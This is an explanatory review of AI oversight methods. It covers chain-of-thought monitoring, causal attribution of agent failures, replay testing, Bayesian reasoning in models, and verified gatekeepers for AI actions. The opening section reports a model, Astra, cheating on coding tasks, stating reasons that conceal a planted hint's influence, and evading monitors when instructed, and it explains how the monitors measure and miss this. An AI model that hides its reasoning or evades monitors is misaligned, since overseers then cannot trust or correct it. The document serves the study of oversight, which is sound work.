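Monitorability can fall from one model to the next, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports such a fall for the company's new flagship, Astra. In one type of test, OpenAI plants a hint and the monitor has to detect whether the hint influenced Astra's answer. In another, the monitor has to detect whether Astra cheated on a programming task. The score multiplies the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor catches by the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything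 scores zero.

A monitor that saw only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Astra wrote shorter reasoning and sometimes none. Most of the gap closed when OpenAI compared longer texts of equal length. The gap remained in two sets of tests, where the planted change had influenced Astra's answer but Astra's text gave a reason that seemed independent of the change.

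A monitor that saw only the actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol. Part of this gain was real, because in some tests Astra's answers cited the planted information more often. But in another test, both models leaked the same confidential figures in a document, and Astra scored better because it hid them less well. A monitor that also saw the reasoning generally did worse with Astra than with Sol.

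Astra also needs written reasoning less. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that Astra can solve mathematics problems that correspond to 30.9 minutes on the institute's time scale without writing any reasoning, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. OpenAI reports that Astra has more control over its own reasoning text, which the company calls "CoT controllability", and that it sometimes evaded monitors when instructed to do so. A model with more CoT controllability may be less controllable in ISO/IEC's sense, because the people in charge can no longer rely on the reasoning text to determine the system's state.

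OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so tasks that require written reasoning should remain visible to a monitor. OpenAI also reports that Astra is more likely than Sol to respect security restrictions. It plans to monitor activations, which would not depend on what the model writes.

Fortune (2026) reports that some outside experts are worried about Astra's "looped" architecture, in which the network passes activations through the same layers repeatedly before it writes a token, so more of the computation can happen without any text. They mainly fear that other companies will copy the technique and take it further. OpenAI says it is quite confident that the architecture did not cause Astra's increased control over its reasoning text. Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers had co-authored a paper in mid-2025 that called chain-of-thought monitoring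 valuable but "fragile".

### Causes with a backup

After a system fails, investigators ask which events caused the failure. A common "but-for" test counts an event as a cause if the failure would not have happened without it. This test gives the wrong answer when a backup cause would have produced the same failure. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) illustrates this with a well-known example. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if Suzy had not thrown, so her throw does not count as a cause under the but-for test, even though it broke the bottle.

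Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of actual causation repairs this by allowing contingencies, which are changes to other variables. Roughly, an event is a cause of an outcome under three conditions:

- Both the event and the outcome happened.
- Under some contingency, the outcome depends on the event. If the event still happens, so does the outcome, even if an analyst sets any of the variables between the two back to their actual values.
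- The description of the event contains nothing superfluous.

For Suzy, the contingency is that Billy does not throw. The bottle then breaks if she throws and survives if she doesn't, so her throw is a cause. For Billy, the contingency is that Suzy does not throw. A careful model includes a variable for whether his rock hits the bottle, which in fact it did not. If the analyst sets this variable back to "no hit", the bottle survives even though Billy threw, so his throw fails the second condition. Without that variable, the definition would count both throws as causes, so the verdict depends partly on how the analyst models the events.

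Hana Chockler and Halpern added a measure of how much each cause mattered. If $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the event, its degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{1+k}$$

When a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, the result depends on each supporter's vote, so $k$ is 0 and each supporter has a responsibility of 1. When the candidate wins by 11 to 0, five other supporters would have to switch before one person's vote decided the result, so $k$ is 5 and each has a responsibility of 1/6. The six supporters' responsibilities in the close election add up to 6, so they are not fractions of a whole.

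The calculation assumes that the investigator knows what happened. If she does not, she can average the responsibility over the possibilities. Chockler and Halpern call this average the degree of blame. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, only one rifle has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

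### Finding the cause in a failing run

This definition is useful in verification because a model checker returns a failing run without showing which events contributed to the failure. For the bank's rule that no message may leave before approval, it might return a run in which the agent opens a file, drafts a letter, schedules it and opens another file, and the server then sends the letter. Causal analysis can discard the opening of the second file and keep the scheduling and the sending. It should also keep the missing approval, although that is not an event in the run.

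Leitner-Fischer (2015), in *Causality Checking of Safety-Critical Software and Systems*, added this analysis to the model checker's search. The method accounts for events that failed to happen and for the order of events, which matters here because an approval after the letter had left would not have helped. It presents the causes as a fault tree, a diagram that safety engineers already use. The case studies included an airbag system and an airport radar. IBM's hardware verification tool RuleBase uses a simpler method that analyses only the failing run and the rule, and marks the causes on the run with red dots. Chockler explains that the amount of computation therefore depends on the length of the run and the rule, not on the size of the whole design.

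The same idea can reveal proofs that succeed for the wrong reason. For example, the rule "every approved applicant receives a letter" holds in a model where nobody is ever approved. A checker can detect this by replacing part of the rule and seeing whether the result changes. At IBM, typically 20% of specifications passed trivially in this way during the first runs on a new hardware design, and every trivial pass pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment.

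In *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement*, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour search logs of many runs for the causes of failures in systems with learned controllers. Their program looks for a failed run that contains a suspected bad decision and a successful run that does not. It then checks that the decision also led to failure in every other run that matches the failed one on the relevant variables. To save time, it looks for the two runs in a small part of the log and merges similar states before the final check.

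One of their test systems is a simulated lunar lander, for which they trained more than 570 neural networks. Two of these networks steered the lander to the same place, low and to the left of the landing pad. One fired the main engine and missed the pad. The other fired the left engine, which pushed the lander to the right, and landed safely. The program identified firing the main engine as the cause of the failure.

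The method processed up to 80,000 lander runs in under 250 seconds on one processor core. Without the simplification, Z3, a widely used SMT solver, exceeded a 20-minute limit with 20,000 runs. The method is sound but not complete, and it does not require causes to be free of superfluous parts.

A failed run and a successful run in a log may differ in more than the decision suspected of causing the failure. In the first step of a test with a simulated F-16 fighter, the autopilot opened the throttle to 64% in a failed climb and kept it closed in a successful one. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour conclude that this first decision caused the failure. But the two flights differed even more in the next step, with full throttle in one and none in the other, so the later decisions may have mattered just as much. To settle this, an engineer would have to repeat the failed flight and change only the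 first decision.

### Which agent failed, and when

The same question arises when several language model agents work on a task together and fail. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Each annotation gives the responsible agent, the decisive step and an explanation. Methods are scored separately on how often they identify the right agent and the right step.

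The step that caused a failure is much harder to identify than the agent responsible. In a log with four agents and 50 steps, a random guess picks the right agent 25% of the time and the right step 2% of the time. *ReplayRCA* (2026) notes that step accuracies on Who&When remain low.

*ReCast* (2026) defines the root cause of a failure as the earliest decisive error. Step $t$ is a decisive error if the task succeeds when the action at $t$ is replaced with a feasible correction and the system runs on from there, with everything before $t$ unchanged.

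This is a but-for test, and it can fail when there are backup causes. Suppose one agent puts an outdated interest rate in the text of a customer's letter, and another puts the same outdated rate in the letter's table. Correcting either error alone leaves the letter wrong, so the log contains no decisive error. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, each error is a cause, and each has a responsibility of 1/2.

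Most methods also never carry out the correction. In Who&When, human experts judged which step was decisive. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether a correction would have prevented the failure.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) objects that nobody can tell by reading a finished log whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it. The paper cites a study of 150 logs in which failures to verify results, one of the study's 14 error types, were also common in successful runs. A reader who finds an unverified result in a failed run may therefore blame it without good reason.

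Who&When Pro, a successor to the original dataset, does execute its counterfactuals. It replays a successful run up to a chosen step, inserts one error and lets the agents continue. This has produced 12,326 labels known to be correct, because each error was inserted at a chosen step. Inserted errors may be easier to find than the ones agents make on their own.

### What a replay has to assume

Replaying a run is harder with language models than with ordinary software, because a second attempt may succeed by chance and make a correction that does nothing appear to work. *ReplayRCA* reports that unguided reruns repaired 6.9% of the failed runs in one dataset.

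This can easily mislead a search for the earliest decisive error. Suppose the real error is at step 20, and an engineer tests each step once, starting from the first. If every replay has a 6.9% chance of succeeding by luck, the probability that at least one of the first 19 steps looks decisive is

$$1 - 0.931^{19} \approx 74\%$$

An engineer has to repeat each replay and compare it with a control. *ReplayRCA* restores the same point in the run twice, once with the changed action and once with the original as a placebo. If the task succeeds in three of ten replays with the change, luck is an unlikely explanation, because at a 6.9% success rate three or more successes would occur only about 3% of the time. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) similarly has the agent choose its action again many times and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. Its validation so far uses artificial cases with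 known causes.

The engineer must also restore the situation exactly. A log may record what an agent read and wrote but omit a changed file, an expired password or the state of an outside website. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) calls for determining, before any attribution, which reconstructed situations are close enough to the original to support later analysis.

Rerunning the whole task avoids having to restore a state halfway through, but the new run may take a different path before it reaches the step in question. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) notes that full reruns are also expensive, and that later steps may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* finds that none of the methods that replay from a fixed point measures and certifies how accurate its replays are.

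Finally, the correction has to be something the agent could have done with the information it had. If an engineer replaces the last step with the correct answer, almost any failed run becomes a success, but this doesn't mean the last step caused the failure. For example, an agent that received a wrong figure at step 3 could not have known the right answer at step 50.

A successful replay gives an engineer a tested correction for one run, though the agent may make the same mistake in another. *ReplayRCA* also tests whether a supervisor can replace an action during a run, before the agent carries it out. It then uses replays to measure how much the replacement improved the outcome. The supervisor has to act without seeing those replays, and in real use some actions, such as emailing a customer, can't be undone and replayed.

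## Bayesian inference as a record of reasoning

Replays find the cause of a failure by experiment, after the event. If a program reaches its conclusion by an explicit Bayesian calculation, an auditor can read off what each piece of evidence contributed. This is easiest to see in the odds form of Bayes' rule. The odds of a hypothesis $H$ are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, written $\bar{H}$. For two pieces of evidence,

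$$\frac{P(H \mid E_1, E_2)}{P(\bar{H} \mid E_1, E_2)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\bar{H})} \times \frac{P(E_1 \mid H)}{P(E_1 \mid \bar{H})} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid H)}{P(E_2 \mid \bar{H})}$$

The last two fractions are likelihood ratios. Each shows how many times more often the evidence occurs when the hypothesis is true than when it is false.

Suppose 1% of the applications a bank receives are fraudulent, which gives prior odds of 1 to 99. In one application, the employer is missing from the company register. This happens in 60% of fraudulent applications and 3% of honest ones, so the likelihood ratio is 20. The applicant's phone number also appears in a stranger's application, which is ten times as common in fraudulent applications as in honest ones. The odds of fraud become $1 \times 20 \times 10$ to 99, or 200 to 99, a probability of about 67%.

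Without the phone number, the odds would be 20 to 99 (17%), and without the register, 10 to 99 (9%). If the applicant shows that she shares a phone with a flatmate, a clerk can remove the factor of 10, which leaves a probability of 17%. An auditor can also question the inputs. If 6% of honest applicants have an unregistered employer instead of 3%, the factor of 20 falls to 10 and the final probability to about 50%. If a program actually does this arithmetic, one record is its log, justification and causal account, although the justification is only as reliable as the numbers in it.

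Multiplying the two factors assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent among fraudulent applications and also among honest ones. Suppose the second item is a warning from a credit agency instead of the phone number. Such warnings are also ten times as common among fraudulent applications, but the agency consults the same company register as the bank. Among applications with an unregistered employer, it issues a warning for 90% of the fraudulent ones and 60% of the honest ones. Once the bank knows that the employer is unregistered, the warning multiplies the odds of fraud by only 1.5. The odds are then 30 to 99, a probability of 23%, but a program that multiplied by 10 would still report 67%.

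When items of evidence are dependent, how much each one contributes also depends on the order in which they are considered. The factors are 20 and 1.5 if the bank looks at the register first, and 10 and 3 if it looks at the warning first. The product is 30 in both cases, so the record has to state the order.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network represents such dependencies with variables and arrows between them. Each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, the variables whose arrows point to it. Multiplying the matching entries from all the tables gives the probability of any complete set of values. In the bank's network, arrows would run from fraud to the register entry and the agency's warning, and from the register entry to the warning.

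A textbook example of a Bayesian network has five variables. A student's intelligence and the difficulty of a course affect her grade, her intelligence also affects her score in the SAT (an American admissions test), and the grade affects her recommendation letter. The grade has three possible values and the others have two, which makes 48 combinations. A table of the probabilities of all combinations would need 47 separate numbers, while the network needs 15. An expert can check each of these, such as the 30% probability that an intelligent student gets a medium grade in a difficult course.

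*BayesL* (Nicoletti, Hahn and Stoelinga, 2025) presents a language for stating properties of a Bayesian network and a program that checks them. For example, a user could ask whether a student with at least a medium grade and a good SAT score would have at least a 70% chance of a strong recommendation letter if an intelligent student had a 90% chance of a high grade in a difficult course. The program raises the probability of that high grade from 50% to 90% and scales the other two grades down from 30% and 20% to 6% and 4%, so that the table row still adds up to 100%. It then adds a temporary variable for the condition on grade and score, runs a standard inference algorithm and gets about 81%, so the answer is yes. A user can also ask whether intelligence gives any further information about the letter once the grade is known, which the program can determine from the network's arrows alone.

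One case study is a network of 76 variables for diagnosing printer problems in Windows 95. The program checked, for example, that an application is working correctly with a probability of at least 99.5% when a network printer produces no output, even if data files are corrupt 90% of the time. Exact calculation took less than a second for each listed property. The other case study is MUNIN, a network of 1,041 variables for diagnosing nerve and muscle diseases. Finding the most probable type of disease given one severe test result took 152 seconds. The exact method ran out of memory when computing the most probable value of every variable at once. Sampling is an alternative, but it gives only statistical guarantees.

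Nicoletti and colleagues give the probability of that severe test result as 0.1 in their text and 0.01 in their table. Anyone with the network can resolve the discrepancy by rerunning the query. As with any model checker, though, the result is only as accurate as the probabilities in the model. Published use in critical systems was also rare for a long time. In *The Assurance of Bayesian Networks for Mission Critical Systems*, Douthwaite (2018) found no literature on Bayesian networks in directly safety-critical roles.

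The arrows in a Bayesian network do not have to represent causes. The probabilities of fraud and of the agency's warning fit an arrow in either direction, because

$$P(\text{fraud})\,P(\text{warning} \mid \text{fraud}) = P(\text{warning})\,P(\text{fraud} \mid \text{warning})$$

Both versions give the right probability of fraud after a warning. But an engineer who read the arrow from warning to fraud as causal would conclude that deleting warnings reduces fraud.

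She may read the arrows causally if each table describes how a variable responds to its parents, regardless of how the parents got their values, and if the network includes every common cause of two or more of its variables. Experiments or knowledge of the mechanism can support a causal reading. Observed data alone usually cannot, because several patterns of arrows may fit the data equally well. BayesL's what-if queries change entries in a table, whereas an intervention replaces a variable's whole table with a fixed value. A what-if query therefore predicts the effect of a real change only if the network is causal and the edit matches the change.

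### Bayesian neural networks

A Bayesian neural network, despite the similar name, is an ordinary neural network with a probability distribution over its parameters. Training normally produces one set of parameters $\theta$. The Bayesian version considers every possible set and weights its prediction by how probable the set is given the training data $D$:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$$

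Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network with millions of parameters, so engineers approximate it. Variational inference fits a simple distribution, often a separate bell curve for each parameter. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network many times, switching off different random neurons each time. A deep ensemble trains several networks from different random starting points and averages their predictions.

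Suppose each of the five networks in an ensemble estimates the probability of default for two applicants. For the first applicant, all five estimates are 40%. For the second, they are 10%, 10%, 20%, 70% and 90%, which also average 40%. By all five estimates, the first case is hard to predict, perhaps because repayment depends on luck. The spread in the second set suggests that the training data contained few similar people, so more data might help. Uncertainty about parameters shows an operator when to distrust an output, but not why the network produced it, for example whether the applicant's postcode mattered.

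These estimates become less reliable when the inputs change. In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues compared several methods on images, text and advertising data that were increasingly distorted or otherwise changed. Calibration got worse for all of the methods, though deep ensembles usually did best. Good calibration on ordinary test data did not guarantee good calibration on changed data.

A more exact posterior does not necessarily solve this. In 2021, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues used 512 specialised processors to approximate the posterior of image classifiers much more closely than usual. The result beat deep ensembles on ordinary test images but was less robust to corrupted ones. A follow-up study explained why, using pictures of handwritten digits. The corner pixels in these pictures are always black, so the parameters attached to them don't affect the fit and remain as random under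 the posterior as under the prior. If noise brightens the corners, those random parameters disturb the output. Ordinary training with a penalty on large parameters avoids this by shrinking them towards zero. The networks in these experiments were small by current standards, but the mechanism does not depend on size.

Later stages of training can also harm calibration. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's answer probabilities on a multiple-choice test were well calibrated after its initial training and much less so after it had learned to follow instructions.

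### Language models and Bayes' rule

A language model can write out an odds calculation for a bank clerk, but the text is a useful record only if the model's conclusions change with evidence as the calculation shows. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests how models respond to evidence when they recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user, then learns which one the user prefers. It has to infer the user's attitudes to departure time, duration, stops and price. There are 624 possible users, few enough for a program to apply Bayes' rule exactly.

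The exact program chose the user's preferred flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 45% to 51%, and human participants from 39% to 47%. These models are old and lack the training in extended reasoning that is common today.

Qiu and colleagues then trained Gemma further in two ways. One version learned from the flights users actually preferred, and the other from the exact program's recommendations, which were often wrong in early rounds. The table shows how often each version chose the right option.

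| Gemma 2 9B | Flights, after one round | Flights, after five rounds | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37% | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| Trained on correct answers | 50% | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| Trained on Bayesian guesses | 57% | 76% | 66% | 73% |

Training on the Bayesian guesses worked better than training on the correct answers. In the first round, the correct answer depends on preferences the model cannot yet know, so a model trained on it may learn to guess too confidently. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a model trained on the Bayesian guesses learns to stay uncertain for longer. The improvement carried over to hotels and shopping, which were not part of this training.

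In a further test with 500 human users, whose choices did not always match their stated preferences, accuracy fell for both the trained models and the exact program, but the models trained on the program's guesses now outperformed it. A Bayesian calculation is optimal only if its assumptions hold, and this program assumed that users never act against their preferences.

Other researchers test whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) compares models' own likelihood ratios for short texts with how far the models' odds moved after reading them. One example is how much "I prefer reading social observers" shifts the odds between Jane Austen and William Shakespeare as the speaker's favourite author. Over 6,460 cases, the correlation between expected and actual updates rose from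 0.48 for the smallest model in the paper's table to 0.74 for one with 15 billion parameters.

All the models adjusted their probabilities too little in response to evidence. For the model with the highest correlation, the slope was 0.48 on a logarithmic scale, so evidence that should have multiplied the odds by 10 typically multiplied them by about 3. Starting from even odds, the model would reach 75% instead of 91%. Imran and colleagues tested only models without instruction training, and they caution that the probability of a phrase may not accurately reflect the belief on which a model acts.

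*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compares GPT-5 with 553 people on questions about the 2020 US presidential election. A common human error is to judge "Biden wins Ohio and Michigan" more probable than "Biden wins Ohio". People made this type of error in 58.5% of such judgements and GPT-5 in 18.8%. GPT-5's probabilities for the two candidates in a state added up to almost exactly 100%, while people's totals were off by an average of 25 percentage points. The experiment did not test how GPT-5's estimates change after new evidence, and GPT-5's training data may have included the election result.

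Bayesian estimates must also satisfy the martingale property, which means that nobody can predict from the current estimate whether the next update will raise or lower it on average. In the bank's case, an application has a 3.57% chance of naming an unregistered employer. If it does, the probability of fraud rises from 1% to 16.8%; otherwise it falls to about 0.41%. The average is $0.0357 \times 16.8\% + 0.9643 \times 0.41\% \approx 1\%$, the same as before the check. If a model regularly moves from 70% to 80% after more reasoning, and from 30% to 20%, the reasoning is reinforcing its initial view. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses this pattern to measure how entrenched a model's views are. According to *Everything Is Prediction*, a review of machine learning as Bayesian inference, language models only partly pass such tests, and the order of the examples in a prompt affects their predictions.

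The latest results are better for models that can reason and use tools. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented families of proteins and laboratory tests so that models could not rely on remembered facts. A model chose experiments, saw the results and stated its probability for each family, which the researchers compared with the exact posterior. Models generally broke Bayes' rule without extended reasoning, but modern models that used it calculated posteriors exactly and stayed consistent over ten or more results. When they could also run code, they closely approximated posteriors that have no exact formula.

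A model that runs code also leaves a better trace, because an operator can save the program, check its likelihood ratios and run it again. The model may still have used the wrong assumptions, and to rely on the record, the operator must make sure that the final decision uses the program's result.

### Bayesian behaviour without Bayesian computation

A system can give Bayesian answers without calculating them by Bayes' rule. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* notes that the best possible predictions can come from quite different algorithms inside a network, such as fitting a line step by step. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues looked inside the two trained versions of Gemma from the flight experiment in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026). They tested in turn whether each version acts like the exact program,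 represents its estimates of the user's preferences, uses those estimates, and turns them into a recommendation correctly.

The version trained on Bayesian guesses agreed with the exact program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers. Simple linear functions could be trained to read estimates of the user's preferences from the activations in the middle layers of both versions, and they worked better in the Bayesian one.

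They then changed the activations to represent a different preference, such as a strong liking for cheap flights. A network that used the new preference should change its recommendation in some cases and keep it in others. The researchers gave both kinds of case equal weight, so a network that ignored the change would score about 50%. The Bayesian version scored 77% and the other version 52%. The upper layers still contained readable estimates, but changing them no longer affected the answer. An auditor who reads an estimate from those layers may therefore be reading a number that no longer affects the decision.

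Finally, they fed the estimates they read from each network into the exact formula for choosing a flight. Agreement with the exact program rose from 84% to 86% for the Bayesian version and from 69% to 78% for the other version. So the Bayesian version makes good use of its estimates, and most of its remaining errors seem to come from the estimates. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the Bayesian version is still not a genuine Bayesian decision maker.

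In an exploratory test, the researchers blocked parts of the attention mechanism so that the Bayesian version could only update round by round, and agreement fell to 56%. When they instead let it gather evidence from all rounds at once, agreement fell only to 68%. The network apparently does not keep a running posterior that it revises after each choice, so it may contain no equivalent of the bank's list of factors for an auditor to find.

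### Referring uncertain cases to a person

An operator can use a system's stated probabilities to choose which cases a person should decide, even if nobody knows how the system produced them. Suppose a wrongly approved loan costs the bank 10,000 euros, a wrongly refused one costs 1,000, and a review by an employee costs 200. If the probability of default is $p$, automatic approval costs $10{,}000p$ on average and automatic refusal costs $1{,}000(1-p)$. Approval is cheaper than a review when $p$ is below 2%, and refusal is cheaper when $p$ is above 80%. The bank should refer applicants between these thresholds to an employee, assuming that its employees decide correctly.

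A model can state the wrong probability or act wrongly on the right one. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these errors in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using artificial problems with known answers. With high reasoning effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors on the simplest problems, and on harder ones most of their losses came from wrong probabilities. GPT-5.5 without reasoning often acted wrongly, choosing the matching action only 87% to 90% of the time even when the researchers gave it the probability.

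An operator can avoid that kind of error by having ordinary code compare the model's probability with the threshold. This also makes the record more reliable. When Sun and colleagues trained a model only on decisions, its actions improved but its stated probabilities did not, so those probabilities would be a poor guide to why the model acted.

In 2017, Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv measured how many ImageNet photographs a network could label without referral while keeping its error rate low. The network could name five labels for each photograph, and its answer counted as right if one of them was correct. Geifman and El-Yaniv used held-out photographs to find a confidence threshold that kept the error rate on answered photographs below 2%, with 99.9% certainty. With this threshold, the network answered almost 60% of the photographs.

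Out of 1,000 photographs, the network would answer about 600, with at most about 12 errors, and refer the other 400 to people. Networks of that generation made roughly 70 to 100 errors when they had to answer all 1,000. If people label the referred images correctly, the referrals prevent about 58 to 88 errors, or one for every five to seven referrals. The network would have been right about the other referred images anyway. A bank could justify this if a mistake cost it more than about seven reviews.

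The cases an AI system is most uncertain about are not always the best ones to refer to people, who may find them difficult too. In 2023, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented CoDoC, which learns from past cases whether doctors or an AI system were more accurate at each level of the AI's confidence. On past data from British breast cancer screening, it reduced false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers, and cut the doctors' workload by 66% compared with the usual practice of two readers per scan.

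A threshold cannot reveal that risk estimates are no longer calibrated. Suppose the bank's software estimates a 1.5% risk for 1,000 applicants and approves them all automatically. If a recession doubles their true risk to 3%, each approval costs the bank 300 euros on average, which is more than a review would cost, but the software still estimates 1.5% and refers nobody for review. As with conformal prediction, the bank can correct this only after it learns which borrowers defaulted.

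## Using a world model to judge actions in advance

A bank that approves too many risky loans can correct its estimates once borrowers start to default. Some failures, such as a burst water main that cuts off a hospital, are too harmful to learn from in this way. Several researchers have therefore suggested using a program that predicts the consequences of each action an AI system proposes and allows the action only if the predicted risk is low enough. Their designs use causal models to predict what an action would do, Bayesian inference to measure how uncertain the prediction is, and a verifier to compare the result with a limit.

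### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of designs with three parts:

| Part | What it takes in | What it gives out |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A situation and a proposed action | What could happen next, with probabilities or ranges |
| Safety specification | A possible course of events | Whether it is acceptable, or how probable it may be |
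| Verifier | The proposal, the world model and the specification | A proof, a bound on the probability of a violation, or no guarantee |

Suppose an AI system runs a town's water supply and proposes to open a valve. According to the world model, this raises the pressure in an old pipe by 1 to 2 bar. The specification limits the pressure to 10 bar. If the pressure is now 7.5 bar, the worst case is 9.5 bar, and the verifier certifies the action. At 8.5 bar, the worst case would be 10.5 bar, so the valve stays shut.

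The verifiers in the yearly competition mostly prove facts about a network's outputs, but whether an output causes harm depends on what happens afterwards. A shield already contains a small model of what happens afterwards, such as the model of the bank's mail server. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, for systems as varied as cars, household robots and DNA synthesisers. As with a shield, the guarantee depends on this model but not on how the AI system arrived at its proposal.

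Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

If each step has a 0.1% chance of error, the chance of completing a plan without any errors is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. One proposal is therefore to certify a system for a limited period, check whether observations still fit the model, and keep a trusted backup controller ready.

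They also rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide. A neural network that simulates the world without explaining its predictions ranks near the bottom. Causal models that experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to agree with the laws of physics rank higher still. One system could combine several kinds, with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it. The model of people can list a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting one, and the verifier must then check the plan against all of them.

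Their ranking of verifiers has 11 levels, from no guarantee to a proof short enough for people to read. Only the top three levels give strong guarantees. At each, a finite amount of computation yields a definite limit on either the probability of failure or the number of cases left unchecked.

### ARIA's change of direction

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme, which David Dalrymple first led. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies the AI's actions. Nine teams joined the applications part of the programme, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first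 AI* (2025).

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI systems to use its tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. The £18 million set aside for this work went to the tools instead, an open-source kit for mathematical modelling and proof.

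ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical processes, and made cybersecurity the main application. Eight cybersecurity projects now share £22 million, according to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices. Nora Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple remains an adviser. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

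The new focus makes the world model much easier to build. To prove that a program is secure, engineers have to model its inputs and what an attacker can do, but not how a town's residents behave. The approach also has a precedent in HACMS, an earlier American programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained test attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with a crew. The work needed for such proofs has grown steeply with the size of the software, and ARIA wants AI agents to do much of it.

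Some work on physical operations continues. The start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. ARIA reports that the team is working with industrial partners to build and test AI tools. The whole programme is due to end in late 2027.

### The most cautious plausible theory

A world model learned from data is uncertain, because several theories may fit the same observations. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guard that estimates the probability of harm under each plausible theory and acts on the highest estimate.

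Suppose the water system now proposes a large increase in pressure. Under theory A, the old pipe is sound and has a 0.1% chance of bursting. Under theory B, it is corroded and has a 30% chance. Given the evidence so far, A has a posterior of 0.9 and B of 0.1. The average probability of a burst is

$$0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.0309$$

The average is about 3.1%, so a guard that uses it with a 5% limit allows the increase. A guard that uses the most cautious plausible theory gets 30% and blocks it.

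If the posteriors are right, 3.1% is the correct probability to bet on. But the risk for this particular pipe is either 0.1% or 30%, so an average below 5% doesn't guarantee that the pipe's actual risk is below 5%. If 100 separate pipes were in this position, the average guard would allow every increase and about three pipes would burst. The cautious guard would prevent these bursts, but only by blocking all 100 increases, about 90 of which carried almost no risk.

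The guard also needs a rule for which theories are plausible. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues rank the theories by posterior and keep each one whose posterior is at least $\alpha$ times the combined posterior of that theory and all more probable ones. With $\alpha = 0.02$, the guard keeps theory B. Suppose an inspection then finds no corrosion, which has a probability of 90% if the pipe is sound and 10% if it is corroded. The posterior of B falls to $0.01/(0.01+0.81)$, about 1.2%, so the guard drops B and allows the increase.

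In this example, engineers can also use the trace to control the system. The guard can record which theory led to the refusal, and an engineer can then choose a test that would confirm or rule out that theory.

The main theorem concerns how often the guard drops the true theory. Misleading evidence can lower the posterior of the true theory, but the probability that it ever falls below $\delta$ times its prior is at most $\delta$. So if

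$$\alpha < \delta \times \text{prior of the true theory}$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the guard never drops the true theory, and its estimate is never below the true risk. If A and B both started at 50%, a cut-off of 0.02 keeps the true theory with a probability of at least 96%. The result holds even when each observation depends on earlier ones, as it does when an agent's actions affect what it sees next.

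A simpler rule for independent observations picks the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability. The products here are 0.0009 for A and 0.03 for B, so this rule also picks B. It gives a valid upper bound once there is enough data, but the theorem does not specify how much is enough.

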